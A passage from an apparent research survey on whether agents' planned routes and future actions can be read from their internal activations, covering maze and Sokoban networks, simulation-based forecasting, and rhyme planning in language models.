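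One vector holds most of the maze, even though the text listed the maze's connections in random order. During training, this map became easier to decode at about the same time as the network got better at solving new mazes. However, some of the other networks solved mazes well even though linear probes could not read a map from them.

These probes tested for walls, so they don't show whether the network had worked out the route at this point. Its errors suggest that finding the route was the hard part. Given the correct path so far, it predicted a random later square with 99.2% accuracy, but the first square after the start with only 86.7%. Many later moves only follow a corridor, while the first often depends on where the whole path leads. In a smaller network, Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found an attention head that attends mostly to squares one step from the current position. Such a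 head could help the network follow a path without representing more than the next square.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks of this type use their map. It studied two six-layer transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, first-layer attention heads copy the two squares of a connection to the semicolon that follows it in the text. In "A–B;", for example, the vector at the semicolon represents the connection between A and B.

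The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find components of these vectors that represent particular connections. Terry has one component per connection. Stan also has a component that all connections share. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed, since editing along a probe's direction would change the shared component too.

Spies and colleagues added a connection by setting its component, at every semicolon, to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its component to zero. They tried this on 200 mazes per connection and counted a success if the network's path fitted the altered maze. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. In Stan, adding worked in 35% of cases and removing never worked. But Stan's failures at removal have a separate cause. The test mazes had to contain an extra connection for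 the researchers to remove, which made their lists of connections longer than those Stan saw in training, and Stan can't handle longer lists. The evidence that adding is easier therefore comes from Terry.

Adding an extra connection to the input text makes Stan fail, but adding the same connection to its activations sometimes produces a sensible path. The part of the network that finds paths therefore seems to generalise better than the part that processes the list of connections.

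These edits show that the networks use their maps to choose a path, but a network could do this without ever representing the whole path at once, by working out each next square from the map. A later study of a language-model agent in grid worlds, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), also found a rough map and the approximate position of the goal, though linear probes recovered the map with only 39.1% accuracy.

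### The goal of the cheese network

A network can represent its apparent goal clearly and still go somewhere else. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional policy network with 3.5 million parameters, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

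Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so an observer who could read the cheese's location perfectly and assumed the agent was going there would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the paths separate predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy.

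One of these distances, the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, helped predict the agent's behaviour even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the path. If the network chose between the two goals by working out the routes, there would be no obvious reason for the straight-line distance to matter. This is indirect evidence that the choice depends partly on how close the cheese is in a straight line.

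The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at them and found 11 that are most active near the cheese. They then replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the paths separate. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Two cheese locations often call for the same move, so we wouldn't expect the first figure to be 100%. Because the move sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place, the channels must also carry other information that affects the agent.

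The researchers could even redirect the agent by changing one activation out of 32,768. They set a point in channel 55 to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, they used the geometric mean of the probabilities along the direct path to the new target,

(*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step *i*. On 13×13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 over all possible targets, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

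If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a direct ten-step path to the target only about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰), though it might still get there after detours. Results also differ widely between targets. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's online post about the work, says that the method works reliably for targets in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent better than any of the edits, so the 11 channels are not the only ones that track the cheese.

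Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner when added, but didn't keep the agent away when subtracted.

The cheese channels may just record where the cheese is, rather than represent it as a goal, while other parts of the network determine whether the agent goes there. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, which fits this interpretation. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a small follow-up project on the same network, also fits it. It found channels in the last convolutional layer that seem to mean "go up", "go right" and so on. Following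 these directions led to the cheese when it was in the top-right area, but often led to the top-right corner when the cheese was elsewhere. These channels are probably more useful than the cheese channels for predicting the agent, but they are so close to the output that they may reveal little beyond the next move.

### Working back from the goal

The clearest example of an internal route comes from a transformer that finds paths in trees, which are branching networks of points without loops. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies this model, which has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Its input is a shuffled list of the connections in a 16-point tree, the starting point (the root) and a goal at the end of a branch. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

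It finds the path backwards. Each point in a tree can have several points below it but only one above, so working back from the goal leaves nothing to choose. The nine-square maze happens to be a tree of this kind, with G as its root. The network would solve it like this:

| Layer | What the attention head does | Stored at the current position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the goal, and combines the two ends of each connection | C |
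| 2 | Finds the square above C | C, B |
| 3 | Finds the square above B | C, B, A |
| 4 | Finds the square above A | C, B, A, D |
| 5 | Finds the square above D | C, B, A, D, G |

When this chain reaches G, the agent's position, the network can output D as the next square. By then, its activations contain the whole route in reverse. Spies and colleagues found a similar first step in Stan and Terry, whose first layers also bring together the two ends of each connection.

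Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. If the head in layer 3 only represents the point two steps above the goal, its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same point there. They made such swaps for each head and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

(*L*(scrubbed) − *L*(random)) / (*L*(model) − *L*(random)).

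Here *L* is the prediction error, measured for the scrubbed network, for random guessing and for the original network. A value of 1 means the swap did no damage. For paths of up to five steps, the result was close to 1. This is good evidence about what each head contributes, whereas ordinary patching would show only that the head matters.

The network has six layers and can climb at most five steps from the goal. For longer paths, it also works backwards from other points in the tree, in parallel. It stores these pieces of path at tokens it doesn't otherwise use, such as commas, and later joins the pieces that overlap. A linear probe could read the pieces with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing them had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little effect at five, and a large effect on longer paths. We would expect this if the network uses the pieces only for longer paths.

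When this isn't enough, the network falls back on favoring points directly below the current one that aren't dead ends. This works fairly well because longer paths in these trees have fewer branches, but it doesn't use a route to the goal. An observer could therefore read the full route from the network in short problems, but in long ones the network may not represent a complete route.

Later work supports the idea that working backwards from the goal is the natural way to find a path. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that write out their intermediate steps. They have to write the path from the goal to the root first, then reverse it to give the path from the root to the goal. The route can therefore be read from the output without a probe.

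Fang and Rajan's *From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports a related result for an agent that must learn each maze from experience. Its three-layer transformer receives a record of earlier exploration, including where the reward was, and predicts the best move from a given position. It does well after encountering the reward only once. In grid mazes, it finds shortcuts it has never seen in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for chance. The network stores intermediate results in the tokens of the exploration record and uses them to choose a move, much as Brinkmann and colleagues' network stores pieces of path. These results can't be a route planned from the agent's current position, because that position comes after the record in the input and each token can draw only on what precedes it. They could, however, include information about how to reach the reward from many positions.

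### Recurrent networks and larger mazes

Some networks produce the entire route as their output. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced a task in which a network receives a picture of a maze and has to mark every pixel on the path from start to goal. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right. Recurrent networks do this by applying the same block of layers again and again. They update an internal state *u* by

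*u*ⱼ = *T*(*u*ⱼ₋₁, *d*),

where *d* is the maze, and then convert the final state into a picture of the route.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested two existing networks of this type, DT-Net and PI-Net. Both had trained only on 9×9 mazes (a 5×5 grid of positions plus the walls between them). With 3,000 updates, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but got worse above 59×59.

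This looks like strong evidence that DT-Net learned a general method, and Knutson and colleagues think it is probably dead-end filling. In the nine-square maze, this method fills in the dead end at E, then F, I and H, which leaves only the route. DT-Net's output matched dead-end filling's in 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including many where both were wrong.

Dead-end filling and DT-Net both fail on mazes with loops. If we remove the wall between F and C in the nine-square maze but leave A and B connected, the outer eight squares form a loop. Only E is a dead end, so dead-end filling fills E and stops, leaving both routes around the loop. DT-Net makes the same kind of mistake, and running it for longer doesn't help.

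Another failure shows that the match with dead-end filling isn't exact. In the training mazes, the start was always a dead end. When the start could have more than one open neighbour, as G does, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. Dead-end filling would still solve these mazes, so DT-Net has learned something close to it that depends on an irrelevant feature of its training data. Testing only on larger mazes would not have revealed this.

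Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes with some loops. Even a few loops greatly improved overall accuracy, but the networks were worse at extending their method to larger mazes. The researchers could no longer match the networks' behaviour to a known algorithm.

DT-Net solves 59×59 mazes, but in 98 of 100 cases its internal state ended up alternating between two points. The route in the output can therefore be stable while the activations behind it keep changing, and a probe trained to read the route from one of the two states might not work on the other.

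Dead-end filling also finds the route only by elimination. After two rounds on the nine-square maze, both H and D are still open, so the state doesn't yet show which way to go. By contrast, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes routes in the Sokoban network that grow from the boxes and the targets.

*Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) describes a newer recurrent network with more observable intermediate behavior. On 39×39 mazes, it outputs a complete sequence of moves after each of 50 internal steps, and its attention moves along a path through the maze while it computes. It gets 96.3% of individual moves right but only 61.6% of complete routes, since one wrong move makes the whole route wrong. The previous version scored 88.8% and 37.4%.

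*TACIT* (2026) suggests that an image model forms the whole route at once instead of building it from the entrance to the exit. This claim is based on visual inspection of the model's outputs at different stages of training, which provide little evidence about the order in which a trained network computes a route.

Models of the brain provide other examples. Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network to predict what it would sense in a maze. When the agent reached a decision point, the network's activity moved ahead along the future path to the reward, as neural activity does in rats. In *REMI* (2025), a planning network steps through the positions between the start and the target, and each position can be decoded along the way. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains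 hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an agent that can pause and sample imagined sequences of its own actions. The last two systems have planning built in, so a readable route is much less surprising in them than in an ordinary policy network.

### Where an observer could read several steps ahead

Of the networks that researchers have analysed in most detail, two give an observer more than a map or a goal:

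| Network | What researchers can read | Does this give the next several steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Text-maze transformers (Ivanitskiy and colleagues, Spies and colleagues) | The connections between squares | No, the observer has to compute a route |
| Cheese network (Mini and colleagues) | The location of the cheese | No, and the agent may go elsewhere |
| Tree transformer (Brinkmann and colleagues) | The path back from the goal, or pieces of it | Yes, for paths of up to five steps |
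| DT-Net (Knutson and colleagues) | The whole route, in its output | Yes, in mazes without loops and after enough updates |

The studies from 2025 and 2026 are compatible with these answers. They add evidence for working backwards and for storing intermediate results, but none finds a hidden route in a network like the cheese agent.

The two networks with readable routes both learned from complete, correct paths, so their training rewarded them for getting the whole route right. This limits what we can conclude from them. *Continuous Memory Machines* also trained on complete paths. General-purpose models can make the route visible by listing it step by step in text. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solves 96% of its picture mazes this way.

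The cheese network learned from rewards and only has to output its next move. It could still have learned to compute a route, as the Sokoban network did with the same kind of training. But a wrong push in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable, while an agent in a maze can always turn back. The cheese was also always in the same corner during training, so heading roughly up and to the right was often good enough. Training a network with the cheese anywhere in the maze would better test whether reinforcement learning leads to an internal route when mistakes can be undone.

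## Do internal activations predict an agent's actions better than simulation does?

Simulation usually gives better predictions than internal activations if the observer has a copy of the agent and an accurate model of its environment. Activations become more useful when the environment model is poor or running the agent takes a lot of compute. Even when a maze network's route can be read from its activations, an observer could instead run a copy of the network in a copy of the maze and watch where it goes.

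Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared predictions from an agent's internals with predictions from simulation, using agents that play Sokoban. They liken reading an agent's internals to recording an animal's neural activity to learn what it plans to do, and simulation to putting the animal in an artificial world and watching it.

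### What each method needs

To predict an agent's actions from its activations, an observer needs access to the activations as the agent runs, plus past examples that pair activations with later actions. The observer trains a predictor on these examples, and each forecast then takes one pass through the predictor. This method fails if the activations contain no information about the later actions, or if the predictor can't extract it. It can also fail in situations unlike the examples.

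Simulation requires a copy of the agent, including any memory it carries between steps, and a model that gives the next state for any state and action. The observer then repeats a simple loop:

1. Give the current state to the copy and see which action it chooses.
2. Use the model to compute the state that this action leads to.
3. Treat the result as the new current state.

Simulation needs no record of the agent's past behaviour, but a wrong state from the environment model can lead the copy to take actions that the real agent won't. If the agent or its environment behaves randomly, the observer has to run the simulation many times and count the outcomes. An event with a 1% chance per run has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs (0.99¹⁰⁰).

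### Forecasting four Sokoban agents

Chung and colleagues compared four agents. MuZero and Thinker are explicit planners, which try out sequences of actions in a learned model of the environment before they act. The DRC is an implicit planner, which has no such model but shows some planning-like behaviour. IMPALA, here a convolutional network without memory, counts as a non-planner.

The observer had to predict the agent's next five actions and, as a separate task, whether the agent would step on a blue tile within those five steps. Blue tiles have no effect on the reward. The baseline version of the observer received only the current state and action. Other versions also received either the agent's inner state or simulated rollouts (sequences of states and actions). Each version was a small transformer trained on up to 50,000 examples.

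| Agent | Inner state given to the predictor | Gain in predicting actions | Gain in predicting the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The rollout its search visited most | Large | Large |
| Thinker | All its rollouts | Large | Large |
| DRC | The contents of its memory | Moderate | None |
| IMPALA | The output of its last convolutional layer | Minimal | None |

Chung and colleagues trained a model of the environment and simulated the DRC and IMPALA inside it. The simulations predicted these two agents' actions very well, and better than the inner states of MuZero and Thinker predicted those agents' actions, even though MuZero and Thinker were the agents whose inner states helped most.

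The large gains for MuZero and Thinker are weak evidence for reading activations, because these agents' inner states already contain explicit sequences of future actions. MuZero's most visited rollout is nearly a forecast, so the predictor hardly has to decode anything. The DRC is a much better test, and simulation predicted its actions clearly better than its activations did.

This result may underestimate what the DRC's activations contain. Chung and colleagues trained their agents on 25 million transitions, a tenth as many as Bush and colleagues used to train the DRC whose planned routes they later decoded. Chung and colleagues' predictor also had to learn how the network stores a plan, whereas Bush and colleagues read each square separately.

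The blue-tile result is particularly surprising if the DRC had a good plan, because a predictor could check whether the planned route crosses the tile. Chung and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the agent probably ignoring the event, but this explains only why the agent's memory wouldn't mark the tile. The predictor could already get the tile's location from the current state. It would be useful to repeat the test with a predictor that reads the route square by square.

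### Accuracy by number of steps

The Sokoban comparison used a single five-step window. Bush and colleagues found that probes on the DRC predicted individual steps little better than the raw board did. They explain that the network may hold several planned paths, and it is usually unclear which one the agent will follow. An observer can therefore know the route for every box without knowing which box the agent will push first.

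*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives figures for several distances. It studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model that moved through a grid one square at a time and reasoned in text before acting. A decoder predicted the next ten actions all at once from the model's activations, so it couldn't use earlier predictions to make later ones.

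Using activations from before the reasoning, the best decoder correctly predicted the first action in 41.5% of cases, all of the first five in 7.3%, and all of the first seven in 3.8%. Using activations from after the reasoning, it correctly predicted the first action in 66.5% of cases, but it was less accurate than before for sequences of five or more actions. The study suggests that reasoning shifts the activations towards the next action and away from the longer route.

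Random guessing would get five actions right only 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline. A path through a grid often continues in one direction, so repeating a single move would probably do better. Comparing the decoder with one that sees only the grid would be more informative.

The same study also used the activations less directly. It decoded a map of the grid from them, computed the best moves on that map and checked whether the agent's action was one of them. Averaged over the grid sizes, it was 82.5% of the time. But the agent's action was among the best moves on the real grid about 87% of the time, so an observer who ignored the activations and assumed the agent would play well would have done slightly better.

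The decoded map was more useful when the agent made mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be coincidence, since there are only four possible moves. Still, reading activations may help most where the agent misunderstands its surroundings, because a simulation can't assume good play there.

### A worse model of the environment

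Chung and colleagues expected simulation to lose its advantage unless the environment model was very accurate. They tested this in three ways, and each produced a different kind of error:

- They reduced the model's internal channels from 128 to 32. It then let the agent push a box through a wall and left out the blue tile.
- They made the environment random. The agent gradually faded from the model's predicted pictures as its position became uncertain.
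- They hid some information, so that the agents couldn't be sure of their own position. The agent disappeared from the predictions altogether.

Predictions from internal activations were generally more robust to these changes than predictions from simulation. Chung and colleagues explain that explicit planners can adapt to a flawed model because they use it throughout training. The DRC and IMPALA are trained without such a model, so a simulation can give them strange boards they haven't learned to handle.

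However, Chung and colleagues tested the reading method on MuZero and Thinker, and the simulation method on the DRC and IMPALA. Differences between the agents could therefore partly explain the difference in robustness. They also trained only one agent of each type for these tests, compared with three for the main results.

As the observer's model gets worse, the DRC's activations must at some point become better predictors of its actions than simulation. The activations don't depend on that model, so they stay just as informative, while simulated rollouts eventually become useless and leave the predictor with only the current state and action. We don't know how bad the model would have to be for the moderate gain from reading the DRC's activations to exceed the gain from simulation.

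### How errors accumulate

A simulator can be accurate at each step and still give poor forecasts. Suppose it gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that *n* steps are all right is 0.95ⁿ:

- 5 steps: 0.77
- 10 steps: 0.60
- 20 steps: 0.36

An error in simulation can affect every later step because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If the simulator moves a box to the wrong square at step 3, the copy of the agent chooses its fourth action based on the wrong board, and its fifth action depends on the result.

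*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a bound for environments with continuous states, from work by Asadi and colleagues. Let *e*(*h*) be the error after *h* steps and ε the most that the model adds at each step. If the environment can multiply an existing error by at most *L* per step, then

*e*(*h*+1) ≤ *L* · *e*(*h*) + ε,

and, starting from no error, *H* steps give

*e*(*H*) ≤ ε(*L*ᴴ − 1)/(*L* − 1).

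With ε = 0.01 and ten steps, the limit is about 0.26 if *L* is 1.2 but only 0.045 if *L* is 0.8. In the second case, earlier errors shrink with each step, so the total never exceeds 0.05 however long the simulation runs. Sokoban isn't continuous, but a small error can still matter a lot, since a box one square out of place can make a level unsolvable.

The assumption that errors are independent may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. A model that is always right on 95% of levels and always wrong on the rest also gets 95% of steps right on average, but its ten-step forecasts are right on 95% of levels instead of 60%. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that model errors can be concentrated in particular states. But one mistake may also put the simulation in an unfamiliar state where more mistakes follow.

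Some errors also matter only for certain forecasts. If the simulation leaves out the blue tile, it may still predict the agent's actions perfectly because the agent ignores the tile, but it can't show whether the agent will step on it. *Towards Safe World Models* similarly distinguishes a model's predictive accuracy from its usefulness for planning decisions.

Researchers can reduce the accumulation of errors by keeping simulations short, or by training several models and distrusting their forecasts where they differ. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that such methods help but none eliminates the problem. Short simulations also miss anything that happens after they end, so a five-step simulation can't show a mistake at step eight.

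### Why a stored plan goes stale

Reading the plan from the agent's memory avoids this feedback. An observer can read the tenth action without computing the first nine states, so a mistake about the third action doesn't affect the reading of the tenth.

Suppose the reader is also right about each action with probability 0.95, and the agent follows its plan. The reader then predicts the tenth action correctly with probability 0.95, compared with about 0.60 for the simulation if no forecast recovers after an error. But the reader's chance of getting all ten actions right is still only about 0.60 if its errors are independent. Reading therefore has a clear advantage for predicting one distant event, such as whether a box will eventually reach a certain square, but not necessarily for predicting the full sequence.

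A plan read from an agent's activations predicts its actions only while the agent keeps to that plan. If the agent has a 5% chance of abandoning the plan at each step, the probability that it is still following the plan after ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, again about 0.60. MuZero runs a new search before every action, and the DRC keeps revising its routes as it moves, so either can abandon a plan that an observer read earlier.

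A simulated copy of the agent also replans, so if the simulated states are accurate, the forecast includes the change of plan at the right step. The simulation also runs any later processing that stops a plan from determining the action, as in the chess puzzles where learned priors override Leela's look-ahead.

The observer can keep its forecast of the next action up to date by rereading the plan after each action, since this usually takes little compute. But if the agent changes its plan at the last moment, the observer may have little time to respond.

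A plan's trace in the activations can also fade quickly. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) studied language-model agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment. It prompted the agents for a plan, then measured how strongly this exchange showed in the activations of 15 layers. On average, the trace was 4.1 times weaker at the second action than at the first.

A faded trace may make the agent's plan harder to read, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the plan has changed. A probe of the activations explained about 85% of the variation in the trace's strength on tasks that weren't used to train it, compared with 58% for the number of steps alone. An observer might use such a probe to judge when a reading is no longer reliable, though it wouldn't directly show whether the agent will depart from the plan.

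### When reading is worth the trouble

In a deterministic game such as Sokoban, an observer with the weights can predict the agent's actions exactly if the agent always picks its most probable action. The rules give every next state, and a copy of the agent with the same memory will make the same moves, so predicting five steps requires running the copy for only five decisions. Chung and colleagues used a learned model even though the exact rules were available, which makes their experiment more relevant to environments whose rules nobody can write down.

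Chess is slightly harder to simulate because the observer also needs the opponent's moves. But in the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, each of the player's moves in the best line is Leela's top choice. An observer could therefore play out the first two moves, run Leela again and get the third move right every time, while their probe gets it right 92% of the time. The probe is useful for showing what Leela computes in a single pass, but simulation predicts the player's next move better.

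Reading an agent's internal state becomes more attractive when simulating the agent takes a lot of computation. Chung and colleagues' MuZero agent performs 100 search simulations to choose one action, so running it for five steps to predict its actions would take 500, and more if the environment is random. The search for a single action already produces a most visited rollout, which can be read instead.

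Simulation takes much more compute for language models that write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, combined the two approaches. They ran OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, ten times on each prompt and recorded how often it repeated its answer. They trained a copy of the model to predict this frequency from the text of one run, so each later forecast needed a single pass instead of reruns.

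The forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.568 with the measured frequencies, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. That is high enough to help decide which answers to check, but far too low to replace the reruns. When Levy and colleagues left the original network unchanged and trained only a simple prediction head on its internal states, the correlation fell to 0.475. A new network of the same design, trained from random weights on the same model-written text, reached 0.477, so access to the original model's activations gave the prediction head no advantage on this task.

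A second task was to predict how much the answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. The method of reading made a large difference here. The trained copy scored 0.723, the prediction head on the unchanged network scored 0.245, and the network with random starting weights scored 0.534.

A probe that predicts an agent's failure may only have learned to recognise difficult tasks, which an observer could do without access to the agent's internals. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a way to test for this. The method takes an agent's hidden states after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, keeps all runs of a task together in either the training or the test data, and measures whether the probe can tell successful runs from failed runs of the same task.

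Trained predictors can also perform poorly on new kinds of task. When Levy and colleagues trained their forecaster on two datasets and applied it to a third, made up of logic puzzles, its correlation for repeated answers was only 0.005. Training it for up to about 600 more steps on the puzzles raised the correlation to 0.438, but required rerunning the original model to produce new labels.

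## Do these methods carry over to language models?

Probes and patching work on language models, but so far they have found much less there than in the game networks. With these methods, researchers can sometimes tell which rhyme a model will use or whether it is about to call a tool (an outside program such as a search engine), but they can't yet reliably predict an agent's next several actions.

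Research on look-ahead in language models began before the chess results. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues showed that the activations at a single token can hold enough information to predict several later ones. This doesn't mean that the model is preparing for those tokens. In 2024, Wu and colleagues asked whether models do prepare, or whether the information that helps with the next token just happens to be useful later as well. *ParaScopes* (2025) calls the second possibility the "breadcrumbs" explanation. *Unlocking the Future* (2024), by Men and colleagues, looked for look-ahead in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. It studied two language models of about 7 billion parameters, which first had to be trained on the task. The task was also made easier by having the models fill in the steps of a plan instead of writing a whole one.

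### What made the games easy to read

In the games, researchers knew where to look for a plan. Leela stores information about a later move on the square where the piece will land, and the Sokoban network marks each square of a route. A plan can be hard to find without a known location, even in a game, as Bush and colleagues found when they probed the Sokoban network for "the action in *n* steps".

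A language model has a vector for each token it has read or written, but none for future tokens. Each vector can depend only on the text up to that token. If the model reads a maze row by row, the vectors for the top row can't encode a route that depends on the rows below. The model would have to store any such route in the vectors of later tokens, and researchers have to guess which ones.

The games also have a small, fixed set of actions, whereas a language-model agent writes commands that are partly open-ended. *SPORK* (2026), a study of how to speed up such agents, interrupted Qwen3-32B just after its first token and forced it to write a tool call. Across five benchmarks, the model named the tool it would later choose in 74.6% to 99.6% of cases, but got the exact arguments (such as the search query) right in only 7.6% to 83.9%. On the benchmark with the lowest figure, accuracy for the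 arguments rose to 61.0% after 80% of the model's written reasoning and 97.5% at the end. This test used the model's output, not its activations, but it suggests that many details of an action don't exist until the model has reasoned about them.

Labels are less of a problem, because researchers can let an agent finish and record what it did, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. But language models usually sample their output, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) restarted models many times from each step of their reasoning and found that restarts from early steps often led to different actions, while restarts from later steps were more consistent. The right label for an early activation is therefore the probability of each action. The paper also found that activations partway through the reasoning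 contain a lot of information about these probabilities.

Finally, Leela and the Sokoban network see the whole board. An agent working on a computer often has to open a file before it knows what to do next, so it may have no complete plan to read. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used a fully visible grid partly because language-model agents, including frontier models, did poorly when they could see only part of it.

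Even when the full state is visible, a model may not represent all of it. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trained language models on sequences of valid Blocksworld actions. Linear probes recovered whether the next action was valid and most facts about the blocks, but they did poorly at recovering which block was on which. An observer would need that information to work out the next moves.

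Unlike the game networks, language models can write out a plan for anyone to read. But the rapid fading that *Plans Fade Fast* measured suggests that the plan may soon have little influence. The fading was similar in all six types of household task, and for short and long plans.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They approximated parts of the model with 30 million "features", components that are rarely active and often represent a recognisable concept.

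Researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude changed the earlier words as well as the last one, so that the line led naturally to "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. In the couplet they examined token by token, such interventions worked only at the line break.

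This is quite close to the result in Leela, where information about a later move affects the present one. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are cases where it worked. The experiments show that Claude can plan a rhyme, but they don't measure how often it does.

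### Replications in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why it isn't enough to decode a later word. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though this requires no planning. They set two conditions:

- Forward planning: an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word.
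- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it.

The first test gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Removing features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying those features by five made failing models much better. The models therefore plan in this task, but only one word ahead.

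The evidence for rhymes is more mixed. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token, a way of changing behaviour called steering. In one example, Gemma2 9B rhymed "wing" with "sing" without steering, but wrote about something "bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

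Steering on the last word of the first line worked in nearly all the models, and Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal. But the next line has to rhyme with that word, so changing its representation is a bit like replacing "wing" with "night" in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should respond to this, even if it selects the rhyming word only at the end of the next line. Steering at the line break is a better test, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

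Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same division with probes and activation patching. In the largest model of each of three families, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme from the line break. They then replaced the activations at one token with those from a line with a different rhyme, in all layers at once, and counted how often the model's second line took the new rhyme:

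| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the 13 models other than Gemma-3-27B exceeded 7% at the line break. These models seem to go back to the rhyme word whenever they need it. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe alone would therefore have suggested a plan where the model doesn't use one.

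In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads. Patching them together had 90% of the effect of patching the line break in the best single layer. These heads resemble the head in Leela that copies information from a later move's landing square. The patching used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to explain.

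Researchers disagree about whether the models also plan backward. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the models complete what was left. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have been leading towards it. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, which the larger ones produced about 40% of the time. But the words the models wrote under steering made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did, so Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan rhymes forward but not backward.

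The difference between the tests probably explains some of this. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and the steering switched on, so the model could find the new rhyme regardless of the other words in the line it was completing. Maar and colleagues removed every other clue, which makes their test more sensitive to weak preparation. The models may prepare slightly for a rhyme without depending on that preparation.

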